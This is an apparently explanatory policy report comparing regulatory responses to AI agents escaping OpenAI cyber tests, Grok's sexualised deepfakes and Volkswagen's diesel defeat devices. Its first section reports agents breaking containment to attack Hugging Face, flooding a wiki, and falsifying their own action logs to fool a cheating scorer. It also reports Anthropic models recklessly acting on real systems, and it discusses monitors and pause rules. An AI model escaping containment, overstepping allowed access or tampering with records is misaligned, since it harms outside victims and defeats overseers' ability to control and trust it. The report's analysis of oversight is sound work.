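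Neither company blamed the other in public. In the statement of 21 July, Delangue thanked OpenAI for its collaboration, and OpenAI gave Hugging Face access to a programme that offers its models to security defenders. This goodwill probably sped up the investigation, but it also meant that the victim put little public pressure on the company responsible. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, points out that the partnership made it easy to overlook that a person who did what the agents did would have committed a series of crimes.

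### What the European Commission heard

On 31 July, a Commission official told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed the Commission of their incidents before these became public, according to *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*. That means OpenAI told the Commission by 21 July, at most a day or so after making the connection.

However, the Commission's powers over providers of general-purpose models did not begin until 2 August, 12 days after OpenAI disclosed the incident. The gap did little harm, because OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model involved on 25 July. It found and shut down another version four days later. If OpenAI had wanted to keep the model running before 2 August, the Commission could only have asked it to stop.

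The AI Office sent its first information requests in late August to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and, by Huxiu's count, more than 30 other companies. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how people use models. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told the Act's scientific panel on 9 October that the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

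On 14 October, 85 days after OpenAI's public disclosure, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating both developers. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing the Euronews story, says that both had already handed over documents voluntarily but the AI Office had judged these insufficient. Part of the decision delay was therefore the time it took to learn that voluntary cooperation would not produce enough information, even from two companies that had come forward on their own.

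### Two episodes that outsiders found

OpenAI was less forthcoming about an episode on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. On 4 September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective, who had reconstructed deleted pages from the edit history, reported that OpenAI's agents had filled the wiki with roughly 17,000 posts. The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode publicly and promised rules for reporting such behaviour, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that the company had stayed quiet for weeks, and Reuters found that its leadership had known weeks earlier.

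Press accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported the hijacking of a German wiki to the Commission. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* says, citing Reuters, that Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed a report had arrived. But Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published on 18 September, says in passing that OpenAI had not reported the incident. Both outlets appear to rely on the same briefing, at which Regnier warned that incident reports were "not just a tick-box". A named spokesperson's confirmation is the better evidence, so OpenAI probably did file a report. Regnier would not say when, so outsiders cannot judge whether it came "without undue delay", as the AI Act requires.

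The second episode involved RubyGems, a public registry of software written in the Ruby programming language. On 11 September, independent security researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had targeted the registry in May and tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm that they had tried to exploit the flaw. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew of the matter and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report.

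OpenAI may have had a defensible reason to treat these episodes differently from the Hugging Face break-in, which it did report. The EU code's deadlines concern security breaches and serious harm, and a wiki full of agents' messages fits neither category well, as The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out. The law is also vague about how serious an incident must be to require a report. But if only serious incidents reach the AI Office, it will miss early signs like the one OpenAI's team saw in May.

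Hugging Face was also an unusually capable victim, with security staff, automated monitoring and enough computing power to analyse the attack within hours. A dormant wiki, by contrast, had nobody watching it. OpenAI found that its agents had also entered four accounts on four other services during the Hugging Face incident, and it promised to notify the owners. When agents reach many small targets, the whole pattern may be visible only in the developer's logs.

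### Whether OpenAI had to report the break-in

Of the three American state laws, only California's SB 53 was in force in July. Because nobody had died or been injured, the break-in could count as a critical safety incident only under the category for models that deceive their developer. Soon after the break-in became public, Arnold and Llerena checked whether it met that category's conditions.

Arnold and Llerena thought the incident arguably met the condition that the deception happen outside a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI had designed the ExploitGym runs to measure hacking in a closed environment, and nobody had planned an attack on a real company. Arnold and Llerena were less sure that there had been deception, because the public did not yet know whether the agents had tried to hide anything. The required increase in catastrophic risk seemed hardest to establish, since financial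 losses were limited and nobody was hurt.

Later evidence strengthens the case that agents tried to deceive the developer. The outside inquiry found in August that agents had done extensive research into falsifying or deleting the records of their own actions, because they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would check those records for cheating. About 7% of the records the investigators assessed contained successful falsifications, all small. Catastrophic risk remains open to dispute, however, and California's Attorney General would have to prove every element to win a penalty for a missed report.

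Federal reviews would not have filled this gap. In June, President Donald Trump ordered that the most powerful AI systems be reviewed before public release, but OpenAI never intended to release the model that did most of the damage.

In Europe, the dispute is about the AI Act's exemption for research, testing and development on models not yet on the market. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, argues that the exemption probably puts the break-in outside the Act's reporting rules. However, the exemption does not cover real-world testing, and MLex (2026) reported that it was unclear how this applies when a model escapes from a closed test and affects real systems. The phrase "real-world testing" suggests something a company does on purpose, which favours OpenAI. But there is little reason to exempt laboratory work once it has harmed people outside the laboratory. Sergey Lagodinsky,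 a German Green MEP, has asked the Commission to explain its interpretation as soon as possible.

The strongest argument for a duty to report rests on the other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale in Europe. DIGITAL SME, an association of small technology companies, argued that the model's provider therefore had to report serious incidents. The model's agents took part in this incident by running code on a Hugging Face server and copying private data. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) also concludes that the incident was reportable, but warns that future ones may not be.

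The outside inquiry estimated that about 95% of the agents involved ran on the unreleased model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI had tested only the unreleased model that week, Hugging Face would have suffered much the same damage, but the legal case for requiring a report would have been far weaker. It makes little sense for a regulator's right to be told about a break-in to depend on which models were tested together.

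### Six days inside OpenAI

OpenAI came under pressure to explain itself before any outsider had seen its records. On 23 July its president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions about the incident, and the next day the company promised a technical report without giving a date, as Fortune (2026) reported. It then invited two nonprofits to examine the agents' behavior: METR and Redwood Research, which studies ways of keeping AI systems under control. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared on the same day as OpenAI's report.

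Three investigators worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. The plan was for two days at the end of July, but OpenAI invited them back twice in August, first to answer questions about the data and then to supply fuller records. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. This was much more detail than OpenAI had published in July.

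OpenAI limited the inquiry to the period from 26 June to 13 July. It did not cover the events in May, the later takeover of OpenAI's own infrastructure, the company's internal investigation or its planned reforms. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and their task did not include checking its claims. The inquiry therefore explains in detail why the agents attacked Hugging Face, but says very little about why people at OpenAI did not stop them earlier.

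METR and Redwood had secured the right to describe the scope and terms of their work. OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. OpenAI limited verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning to thirty, although the investigators' private report contained more than a hundred. It also removed some details of how it had trained and used the unreleased model. METR states that, apart from the redactions it marks, nothing important to its conclusions was removed. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

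The sharpest criticism of these terms comes from the investigators themselves. They write that they knew developers might stop inviting outsiders in, and that this affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their conclusions, but an investigator who depends on the next invitation has a reason to soften the current report, even if nobody asks for that. A broader objection, in Huxiu's commentary, is that a company's examination of itself cannot replace legal accountability. Others call for compulsory independent investigations for the same reason.

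Another weakness was that the investigators used AI agents for most of the analysis, because three people could not read about 1,300 very long records in six days. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. The investigators caught several errors and expected that they had missed others. They found no sign that the model had lied to them, but were not confident that they would have noticed.

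### Who can now stop a test

As one of its reforms, OpenAI plans to "clarify decision rights" for incidents in which models act against their instructions, including who can pause or end a run, isolate systems, notify affected parties and approve a restart. By late August, it had not published which post would hold each right. The decision to restart deserves as much attention as the decision to stop, because OpenAI halted the agents' activity in early July and then let it resume two days later.

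A more specific rule applies to the most severe alerts from automated systems that monitor models' written reasoning. These alerts page security and research staff at any hour. If the staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. On 27 June, responders advised letting the activity continue after confirming that it was real. Under the new rule, they could justify that advice only if the alert were a false alarm.

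On 19 July, a 30-minute limit would have required a pause by 12:33 UTC, about five hours before OpenAI began stopping the tests and two hours before the agents read the stored secrets. This may overstate the rule's benefit, because the alert that day came from a different kind of tool, and nobody could have been sure at first that it belonged in the most severe class.

OpenAI also states that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI had improved its monitors with hindsight to find this sort of behaviour, and the next incident may look different. Küsters is generally sceptical of such monitoring, because spotting trouble in one record is much easier than raising a useful alarm across millions. Every false alarm also takes up research time, which will tempt managers to classify fewer alerts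 as severe. OpenAI is building tools that would end a test automatically if nobody answered the page.

In September, OpenAI added an internal framework meant to speed up incident reporting and disclosed further cases of misbehaviour. Under these reforms, the company still makes the decisions. Hugging Face could direct its warning better next time, but it would still have no right to trigger a pause.

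### Anthropic's incidents and the British tests

Anthropic's models also broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The company disclosed four such incidents between 30 July and 9 September and reviewed them in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

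OpenAI's agents had to overcome controls meant to contain them, while Anthropic's had an open connection from the start. A routine network check before each test could have prevented Anthropic's incidents, but it would not have been enough at OpenAI, where the barriers were in place and failed. OpenAI therefore had a greater need for a quick way to stop a run in progress.

Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four cases. If that is right, the cases fall outside the American state laws' category for deceptive models, and California could not have required a report even though the models had entered real organisations' systems. Anthropic still told the Commission about its first incidents before making them public.

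UK government testers reported a separate incident, which Anthropic did not count among its four. The AI Security Institute can end its own tests as soon as agents misbehave, without first persuading a developer that the evidence is serious.

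## Grok's sexualised images, 2026

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social media platform X used its chatbot, Grok, to turn photographs of real people, mostly women and girls, into sexualised images without their consent. A user would reply to somebody's photo with a request such as "put her in a bikini", and Grok would post the altered picture publicly. Elon Musk's company xAI develops and hosts Grok, so it could change the chatbot's output for every user within hours.

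Everyone knew from the start which company was responsible for Grok's images, whereas OpenAI and Hugging Face needed days to work out whose agents had caused the break-in. But each authority that wanted Grok changed had power over only part of the problem, such as the platform, the personal data in the photos or internet access in one country.

### Who raised the alarm

Journalists reported as early as May 2025 that Grok would undress women on request. According to a Virginia lawsuit cited in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026), image generation and editing were released to all users in December. By the end of that month, asking Grok to undress women had become a trend. Women complained about pictures of themselves, and journalists and researchers began counting the images. On 2 January 2026, French ministers reported Grok's output to prosecutors as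 "manifestly illegal".

Evidence of the problem was easy to get, because the pictures appeared on X itself. On 2 January, a message from Grok's account acknowledged lapses in its safeguards, but a chatbot's message is weak evidence of what staff knew. A firmer date for when they knew is 5 January, when Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom (2026), contacted X. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *British watchdog opens Grok AI illegal-content probe* (2026), Ofcom gave X until 9 January to explain itself. Almost all the delay after that came from deciding what to do.

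### How many images

| Period | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 25 December to 1 January | Researchers analysed 20,000 images that Grok had generated | About 2% showed people who looked 18 or younger |
| 2 January | Reuters reviewed ten minutes of requests to Grok | 102 attempts to put women in bikinis |
| 5 to 6 January | A researcher's analysis covered 24 hours of Grok's output on X | 6,700 sexually suggestive or nudified images an hour |
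| Early January | AI Forensics, a Paris nonprofit, examined 800 recovered items from Grok's own website and app | Almost 10% appeared to show very young people in sexual activity |
| 11 days around the new year | The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated the total | About 3 million sexualised images |

These figures measure different things. Reuters counted requests, whether or not Grok obeyed them. AI Forensics used only the material it could recover, so its 10% is weak evidence about Grok's output as a whole. The campaign group's estimate, reported in Particle's *EU Opens Formal DSA Probe Into X's Grok Over Sexualized Deepfakes*, works out at about 11,400 images an hour, 1.7 times the rate for 5 to 6 January. Different days and different definitions of "sexualised" could explain that gap. Even at the lower rate, users would have made about 640,000 more images in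 the four days between Ofcom's first contact and xAI's first restriction.

The number of images showing children is less certain. Citing the same campaign group, Vergnolle (2026) writes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that Grok generated at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. This figure is an estimate, so "at least" is probably too strong. Countries also differ on which images legally count as abuse material, though no plausible correction would make the number small.

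### What the authorities and the company did

Authorities in Europe, Asia and North America acted within seven weeks. Cyprus Mail's *Grok faces global scrutiny for sexualised AI deepfakes* (2026) lists many of them.

| Date in 2026 | Act | Legal basis | What the authority could compel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 January | French ministers alert prosecutors | Criminal law | Searches and, after a conviction, penalties |
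| Early January | India sends X a formal notice | X's due-diligence duties | Changes, on pain of losing legal protections |
| 8 January | The European Commission extends an order to X to keep documents | Digital Services Act | Preservation of records on Grok until the end of 2026 |
| 9 January | xAI limits Grok's image replies on X to paying users | The company's own decision | |
| 9 January | Japan's Cabinet Office summons X's local subsidiary | AI Promotion Act | Nothing; it could only issue non-binding guidance |
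| 10 January | Indonesia blocks Grok, until 1 February | Rules for electronic system providers | Loss of access, with conditions for reopening |
| 11 January | Malaysia blocks Grok, until 23 January | Communications regulation | Loss of access |
| 12 January | Ofcom investigates X | Online Safety Act 2023 | Information, and fines of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater; a court can order blocking |
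| 14 January | California's attorney general investigates xAI | State law | Remedies through the courts |
| 14 January | X announces that Grok will no longer edit real people into revealing clothing | The company's own decision | |
| 16 January | The Philippines blocks Grok, until 21 January | Laws on child pornography and cybercrime | Loss of access |
| 26 January | The European Commission opens proceedings against X | Digital Services Act | Information, interim measures, and fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover |
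| 3 February | Britain's Information Commissioner investigates X and xAI | Data protection law | Changes to how they use personal data, and fines |
| By 17 February | Ireland's data protection authority investigates X | EU and Irish data protection law | Changes to how X uses personal data, and fines |

California also sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter on 16 January, according to Intelligibberish's *Grok's Deepfake Reckoning* (2026). The state's attorney general would have to go to court to enforce the letter. A week later, 35 state attorneys general called on xAI to stop Grok producing sexual deepfakes.

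### What made xAI restrict Grok

The national blocks cannot explain the paywall, because xAI announced it overnight on 8 to 9 January, a day before Indonesia acted and three days before Ofcom opened its investigation. By then the company had faced a week of bad press, Ofcom's deadline was about to expire, and the Commission had just extended its document order. The Decoder's *EU orders X to preserve all Grok-related documents through 2026* notes that this did not amount to a new formal investigation. Publicity and informal pressure are therefore the best explanation for the paywall. It gave people a reason to subscribe but was a weak measure, since everyone could still use X's "Edit image" button and the separate Grok website and app.

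The editing ban of 14 January is harder to explain because so much happened in the preceding four days. *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes*, a commentary by the law firm CMS, attributes the change to "mounting pressure" after Ofcom and California opened their investigations. But California announced its investigation on the same day as the ban, and xAI may have made its decision earlier. The two blocks also came before the ban.

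Legal risk probably influenced X's restrictions. Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act* describes a limit that applied in jurisdictions where such images are illegal, and X would have had little reason to follow national borders if it had worried only about its reputation. This does not show how much of the effect came from the blocks and how much from the investigations, because both were forms of legal pressure.

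The best evidence that the blocks worked comes from the terms on which governments lifted them. The Philippines restored access after five days, once xAI had committed to protecting children by removing specific tools. Tech Policy Press' *Regulators are going after Grok and X* reports that Indonesia required formal registration and changes to content moderation. Malaysia restored access after X added safety measures, but these may have been the measures X had already announced on 14 January.

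The Commission's formal proceedings and both data protection investigations began after the editing ban and so cannot have caused it, though xAI may have seen them coming. xAI may also have felt pressure through other companies. On 9 January, three American senators asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores, and Musk's companies would probably have lost more users from that than from a block in Malaysia. The order of events does not rule out this pressure as a cause, or show what xAI would have done if nobody had threatened it. Internal messages might. The Commission has ordered X to keep them until 31 December 2026, and could extend the order again.

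xAI also changed less than its announcements suggested. Reporters found on 26 January that X and Grok still let users digitally undress people. According to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026), dozens of non-consensual sexual deepfakes were still accessible on Grok's website in June, and guides to getting around the restrictions circulated openly. By then, financial concerns may have added to the pressure. SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI in February, put the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million in its stock-market filing.

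### Whether the law reached the chatbot

Ofcom had power over X but very little over the standalone Grok service. The Online Safety Act covers a chatbot only if its users can share content with each other, if it searches several websites or databases, or if it can generate pornography. When a user makes an image alone with a chatbot, without a web search, the Act generally applies only if the image is pornographic, and then the provider's duty is to check users' ages. Ofcom therefore said in February that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone service. Yet the most graphic material journalists found came from Grok's website and app.

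Britain's criminal law had a similar gap. Sharing an intimate image of an adult without consent was already an offence in January, but creating or requesting one became an offence only on 6 February.

heise online's *Sexual deepfakes from Grok on X* reports that the European Commission had no direct leverage over AI systems like Grok at the time, because its enforcement powers under the AI Act had not yet begun. The Commission had questioned X about Grok in September 2025, after the chatbot produced antisemitic posts, and it again acted through the platform. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. The Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) states that the investigation will examine whether X sent the Commission a special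 risk report before deploying Grok's functions.

The case therefore depends partly on whether Grok belongs to X's service. X published three annual risk reports without assessing Grok, one of which rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle, who studied the legal and technical links between Grok and X, argues that Grok is either part of X or a related system, and that X should have included it in the reports. That seems hard to dispute for the chatbot that replies publicly under X's posts, but less obvious for the separate Grok app. The Commission also has a useful precedent. It fined the shopping platform Temu partly because Temu's risk assessment relied on general information about e-commerce and neglected its own service, according to the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (2026).

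Competence was clearer inside the EU. When the Commission opened its case, national authorities lost their DSA powers over the same suspected infringements, according to its full announcement on IT-Online. Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, which supervises X because the platform's European company is in Dublin, stayed associated with the investigation. Ireland took the lead on data protection. Werner (2026) reports in *Ofcom Opens Probe into X as Global Regulators Move Against Grok* that Italy's authority warned the public about Grok but coordinated with its Irish counterpart.

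The Dutch foundation Offlimits avoided these divisions by going to court, where a civil claimant does not have to be the competent regulator and can name every company that might be responsible. On 24 February it summoned xAI, X's American company and X's Irish company together, and a judge in urgent proceedings gave an interim judgment 30 days later (Amsterdam District Court, *Interim Judgement*, 2026).

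### Users or safeguards

xAI has mostly blamed its users. In July 2026 it sued a South Carolina man for allegedly making child sexual abuse material with Grok, its first such case, while other plaintiffs were arguing in court that the company was responsible, as Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, reports. When Virginia and Oregon sued under their consumer protection laws on 23 November, the company, by then called SpaceXSI, said that it had acted promptly after "bad actors" misused the image tool. Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, said in the lawsuit that weak safeguards "were not a failure but a feature".

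Both accusations may be correct, because a user can commit a crime with a tool that its maker should have built differently. Still, Vergnolle cites reporting based on internal documents that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. If that is accurate, it is hard to blame the scale of the problem on bad actors alone.

### Where the cases stand in December 2026

Ofcom's investigation is nearly eleven months old and still open. *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), updated on 14 October, narrows it to X's duties on illegal content. Ofcom had also found that some accounts without age verification could reach pornography on X. That fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok, and X fixed it when told. Ofcom must still issue a provisional notice and hear X's response before it can decide against the company. Ofcom has promised an update before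 the end of the year.

The Commission had not decided its case by 3 December. Its earlier proceedings against X, over matters such as deceptive design and advertising transparency, took almost two years to produce a €120 million fine. At the same pace, a Grok decision would come in early 2028. Coimisiún na Meán opened a separate case on X's age checks in September under Ireland's Online Safety Code.

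Canada's privacy commissioner found in June that Grok had violated Canadian privacy law. French police searched X's Paris offices in February, and prosecutors continued their investigation after Musk ignored a summons in April. Irish police had 244 investigations by March, about half of them into child sexual abuse material. California's investigation and those of the British and Irish data protection authorities have no known outcome. The Virginia and Oregon lawsuits are only weeks old. An EU ban on AI tools that undress people took effect at the beginning of December, though Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed a new rule more than it needed to enforce its existing ones.

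### Many regulators at once

The gaps in each authority's powers are a good reason for several to act. Ofcom could not investigate the standalone Grok service over its creation of illegal images, but Britain's Information Commissioner could investigate xAI's use of personal data in developing and deploying Grok. This resembles Landau's case for redundancy, since one effective intervention can be enough. National blocks protected people in Indonesia and Malaysia, at least from casual use of Grok, long before any investigator could finish.

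Having many regulators also makes political pressure less effective, because a government can threaten one regulator far more easily than a dozen. After Keir Starmer, then Britain's prime minister, raised the possibility of banning X, an American member of Congress called for sanctions against Britain if it did. The American administration has also pressed European regulators to relax their enforcement of the DSA.

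The drawback of split decision rights is that a company can settle with each country separately. Governments reopened access in return for commitments, X tied some limits to local law, and Grok was still hosting sexual deepfakes in June. If the countries that blocked Grok had agreed on one set of conditions and one test of whether xAI had met them, xAI would have found it harder to satisfy them with partial fixes. Blocks also prevent lawful uses, and Ofcom says it would not seek them routinely, because of the effect on freedom of expression.

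Authorities kept opening new cases in January 2026, which does not fit Ting's worry that agencies leave the work to each other. The greater waste is likely to be in the long investigations. Ofcom, the Commission and the two data protection authorities must each establish, under their own laws, how Grok's image tool worked, what X knew and when. X and xAI have to answer much the same questions several times while the images remain in circulation.

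## Diesel emissions in the EU

Many authorities opened cases against Grok within weeks. In contrast, 28 national authorities were responsible for enforcing an EU ban on software that cheats diesel emissions tests, and none of them looked for it before September 2015. That month, American regulators announced that Volkswagen had fitted such software to hundreds of thousands of cars. When the software detected a laboratory test, it turned the pollution controls fully on. In normal driving it weakened them, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides (NOx), gases that irritate the lungs. The European Commission's scientists had told member states almost five years earlier that diesel cars far exceeded their NOx limits on the road.

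### One approval for the whole EU

Before a carmaker can sell a new model in the EU, one national authority must certify that the model meets the rules. This step is called type approval, and the certificate is valid in every member state. *Report on the inquiry into emission measurements in the automotive sector* (Gieseke and Gerbrandy, 2017), the result of a year-long European Parliament inquiry, describes how the system worked at the time. The carmaker chose the authority and usually the testing firm, and the tests often took place in the carmaker's own laboratory. Authorities and testing firms got part of their income from carmakers' fees, so a strict authority risked losing business to a lenient one, though speed, language and long-standing relationships also influenced carmakers' choices.

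The emissions test was a fixed drive on rollers that lasted about 20 minutes and began with a cold engine at 20 to 30 °C. EU law separately banned defeat devices, which reduce the effectiveness of a car's emission controls in normal use, unless the carmaker needed them for reasons such as protecting the engine from damage. But a car with a defeat device passes the roller test because the device is designed to make it pass. Landau's case for redundancy depends on authorities making different mistakes. All 28 authorities relied on the same test, so they all missed the same fault, and another authority using that test would have missed it too.

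Until September 2020, only the national authority that had granted a car model's type approval could effectively withdraw it. Any other country that found a fault had to persuade that authority to act. The Commission could not fine a carmaker or order a recall. Its main enforcement tool was the infringement procedure, a legal action against a member state that fails to apply EU law. Type approval was thus a national decision, unlike the composite procedures for failing banks, which involve both national and EU authorities. The EU's courts have developed a separate doctrine for those procedures.

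### What the Commission's scientists measured

From 2007 the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, drove ordinary cars on public roads with portable instruments that measured their exhaust. Its 2011 study covered twelve cars: six diesel, five petrol and one hybrid. A second study in 2013 added three diesels. The researchers drove all the cars on the same four routes and compared the results with laboratory tests.

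The petrol cars' emissions generally stayed under control on the road, but the diesels' average NOx emissions were two to four times the legal limit and reached 14 times the limit on some stretches.

The researchers wanted to find out whether road testing was practical, not to find violators. The Joint Research Centre's 2015 note, *JRC 2011 and 2013 studies on methodologies to measure light-duty vehicle emissions*, explains that they mostly used whatever cars rental firms had available and could not check how well the cars had been maintained. Traffic and weather also varied. These are fair reasons not to treat the results as proof against any particular model. However, the studies identified the cars only by letters, so a national authority that read them could not tell which cars' approvals to question. The 2015 note did name the brands. The diesels included a Volkswagen Golf, Multivan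 and Passat, along with models from Fiat, Renault and BMW.

### Where the findings went

The general finding reached the people who could act on it. Commission departments discussed it in September 2010, and the researchers presented it to member states and industry at a workshop on 23 November. A German transport ministry file, later released through the Bundestag, contains the Joint Research Centre's *Analyzing on-road emissions of light-duty vehicles with Portable Emission Measurement Systems* (2011). Germany was one of four countries that had approved Volkswagen Group cars.

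Most of the experts and officials who later testified had blamed the gap on an outdated test and on carmakers who tuned their engines to pass it. Few suspected illegal software, although American regulators had caught carmakers using defeat devices in the 1990s. The Commission therefore set out to design a better test. It created a working group in January 2011 and initially planned to apply road tests from 2014. More than half of the group's participants came from the car industry, and they kept reopening settled questions. In March 2015, several member states delayed a vote on the first part of the new rules by two months. The road test applied to new models from September 2017, and at first it let diesels emit 168 milligrams of NOx per kilometre, more than twice the legal limit of 80.

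A new test could not reduce emissions from cars already on the road. The environment commissioner, Janez Potočnik, proposed examining what could be done about those cars. The industry commissioner, Antonio Tajani, did not pursue the proposal, on the grounds that no legal action was possible against cars that had passed the existing test.

A more specific warning came on 30 April 2012, when a Joint Research Centre e-mail described a diesel car that met its emissions limits only between 20 and 30 °C, exactly the temperature range of the official test. Conditions at the start also affected the engine's behaviour for at least 20 minutes, about as long as the test lasted. An official in the industry department replied that this was "a clear case of 'hard' cycle beating", meaning that the carmaker had tuned the car to the test. The official copied in the environment and transport departments, but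 nobody followed up the warning.

The industry department's director and director-general told the inquiry that they had not known about the e-mail. The e-mail proves that officials had the evidence, but the claim that it never reached their superiors rests on the word of those superiors, who would otherwise share the blame. Whether or not they knew, the department's obvious next step was to use the Commission's right to ask national authorities how a car's emission controls worked at low temperatures, but the Commission never used that right.

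Another loss is better documented. On 19 November 2014, the head of the environment department wrote to the head of the industry department about reducing car emissions and complained of repeated delays. An annex to the letter did not reach the industry department until 24 September 2015, ten months late and six days after the American announcement about Volkswagen. As at OpenAI, evidence went missing between colleagues in the same organisation.

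### Sixteen months in the United States

American regulators did not discover the problem themselves either. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a nonprofit research group, commissioned road tests from West Virginia University. The university team first proposed a budget of about $194,000 but received about $69,000, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

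Thompson, Carder and colleagues tested three diesel cars with portable instruments on set routes in California and published the results in May 2014 in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*. They also drove one of the cars nearly 4,000 kilometres, mostly on highways between California and Washington State (summary of ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S*). Two of the cars also underwent tests in the laboratory of the California Air Resources Board, the state's air pollution regulator. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted NOx and another 5 to 20 times (West Virginia University, *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles*, 2015).

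California and the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began investigating that same month. In December, Volkswagen said it had found the cause and began a voluntary recall of nearly 500,000 cars. California tested repaired cars in May 2015, found the results unsatisfactory and told both Volkswagen and the EPA. Several technical meetings followed, and the regulators demanded an explanation. Volkswagen admitted to the defeat device on 3 September. On 18 September, the EPA issued a notice of violation covering about 482,000 cars.

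| From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|
| West Virginia University's results (15 May 2014) | EPA notice to Volkswagen (18 September 2015) | 16 months |
| Joint Research Centre presents its results to member states (23 November 2010) | EPA notice to Volkswagen | 4 years 10 months |
| E-mail about "cycle beating" (30 April 2012) | EPA notice to Volkswagen | 3 years 5 months |
| Joint Research Centre presents its results to member states (23 November 2010) | Commission's first infringement proceedings over car emissions (8 December 2016) | 6 years |

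The European delays are counted to September 2015, when the EPA acted, and would have been longer if it had not. The e-mail is also an imperfect starting point for the Volkswagen case, because the inquiry does not name the car the e-mail described. November 2010 is a fairer starting point for comparison, because the Joint Research Centre presented much the same finding then as West Virginia University did in May 2014. Both found that diesel cars could pollute far more on the road than the rules allowed, but neither had found the software.

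The division of powers cannot explain the whole difference. The university team that detected the problem in the United States also had no authority over carmakers, but its results set off an investigation within weeks. In Europe, the general finding also reached national authorities quickly, and most of the delay came afterwards. Volkswagen announced a recall of 8.5 million cars in Europe only 27 days after the American notice became public. The German authority had always had the power to withdraw its approval, and Germany's transport minister, Alexander Dobrindt, said Volkswagen had agreed to the recall because the authority was about to do so.

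The American limit was about 44 milligrams of NOx per kilometre, while Europe's Euro 5 standard allowed 180. A car emitting 660 milligrams would have been at 15 times the American limit but less than four times the European one, so the same exhaust looked much more suspicious in California. American regulators also borrowed cars from private owners to check how clean they stayed in use. The EPA set the standards, approved the cars and was responsible for air quality, whereas in the Commission, emission standards and air quality belonged to different departments with different goals.

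Europe also had more to lose, because diesels made up more than half of new cars in almost every member state, partly because governments had encouraged them as a way to cut carbon dioxide. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Commission and national governments were anxious not to burden carmakers.

Perhaps the most important difference was how regulators responded to a bad emissions result. The EPA treated it as a possible violation and required the manufacturer to explain its emission controls. European carmakers had no general duty to disclose such details until 2016, and no approval authority asked for them. Nothing in the law prevented authorities from asking or from running extra tests, but they mostly regarded a pass on the laboratory roller test as sufficient.

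The American regulators also controlled the repair. In January 2016, California rejected Volkswagen's recall plan for its two-litre diesels, and the EPA agreed that it was not good enough, according to the EPA's *California Air Resources Board rejects VW 2-liter diesel recall plan*. No EU body could reject a recall plan for the whole of Europe.

### Germany, Italy and Fiat

After September 2015, seven European countries ran extra tests and found a great deal of odd emissions behaviour. In the French programme, only 4 of 52 cars met their limit outside the laboratory. Yet apart from the Volkswagens already known about, no authority concluded that a model it had approved itself contained an illegal defeat device. Carmakers usually said that their software protected the engine, and the authorities usually accepted this.

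The only open challenge came from another country's authority, when German testers alleged that certain Fiat Chrysler cars had illegal defeat devices. Italy had approved the cars and disagreed, so Germany could not get the approval withdrawn. Germany may have been more willing to find fault with a foreign carmaker a year after the Volkswagen scandal, and Italy had a reason to protect Fiat. An outside judge might have been useful, because these motives don't show who was right about the software.

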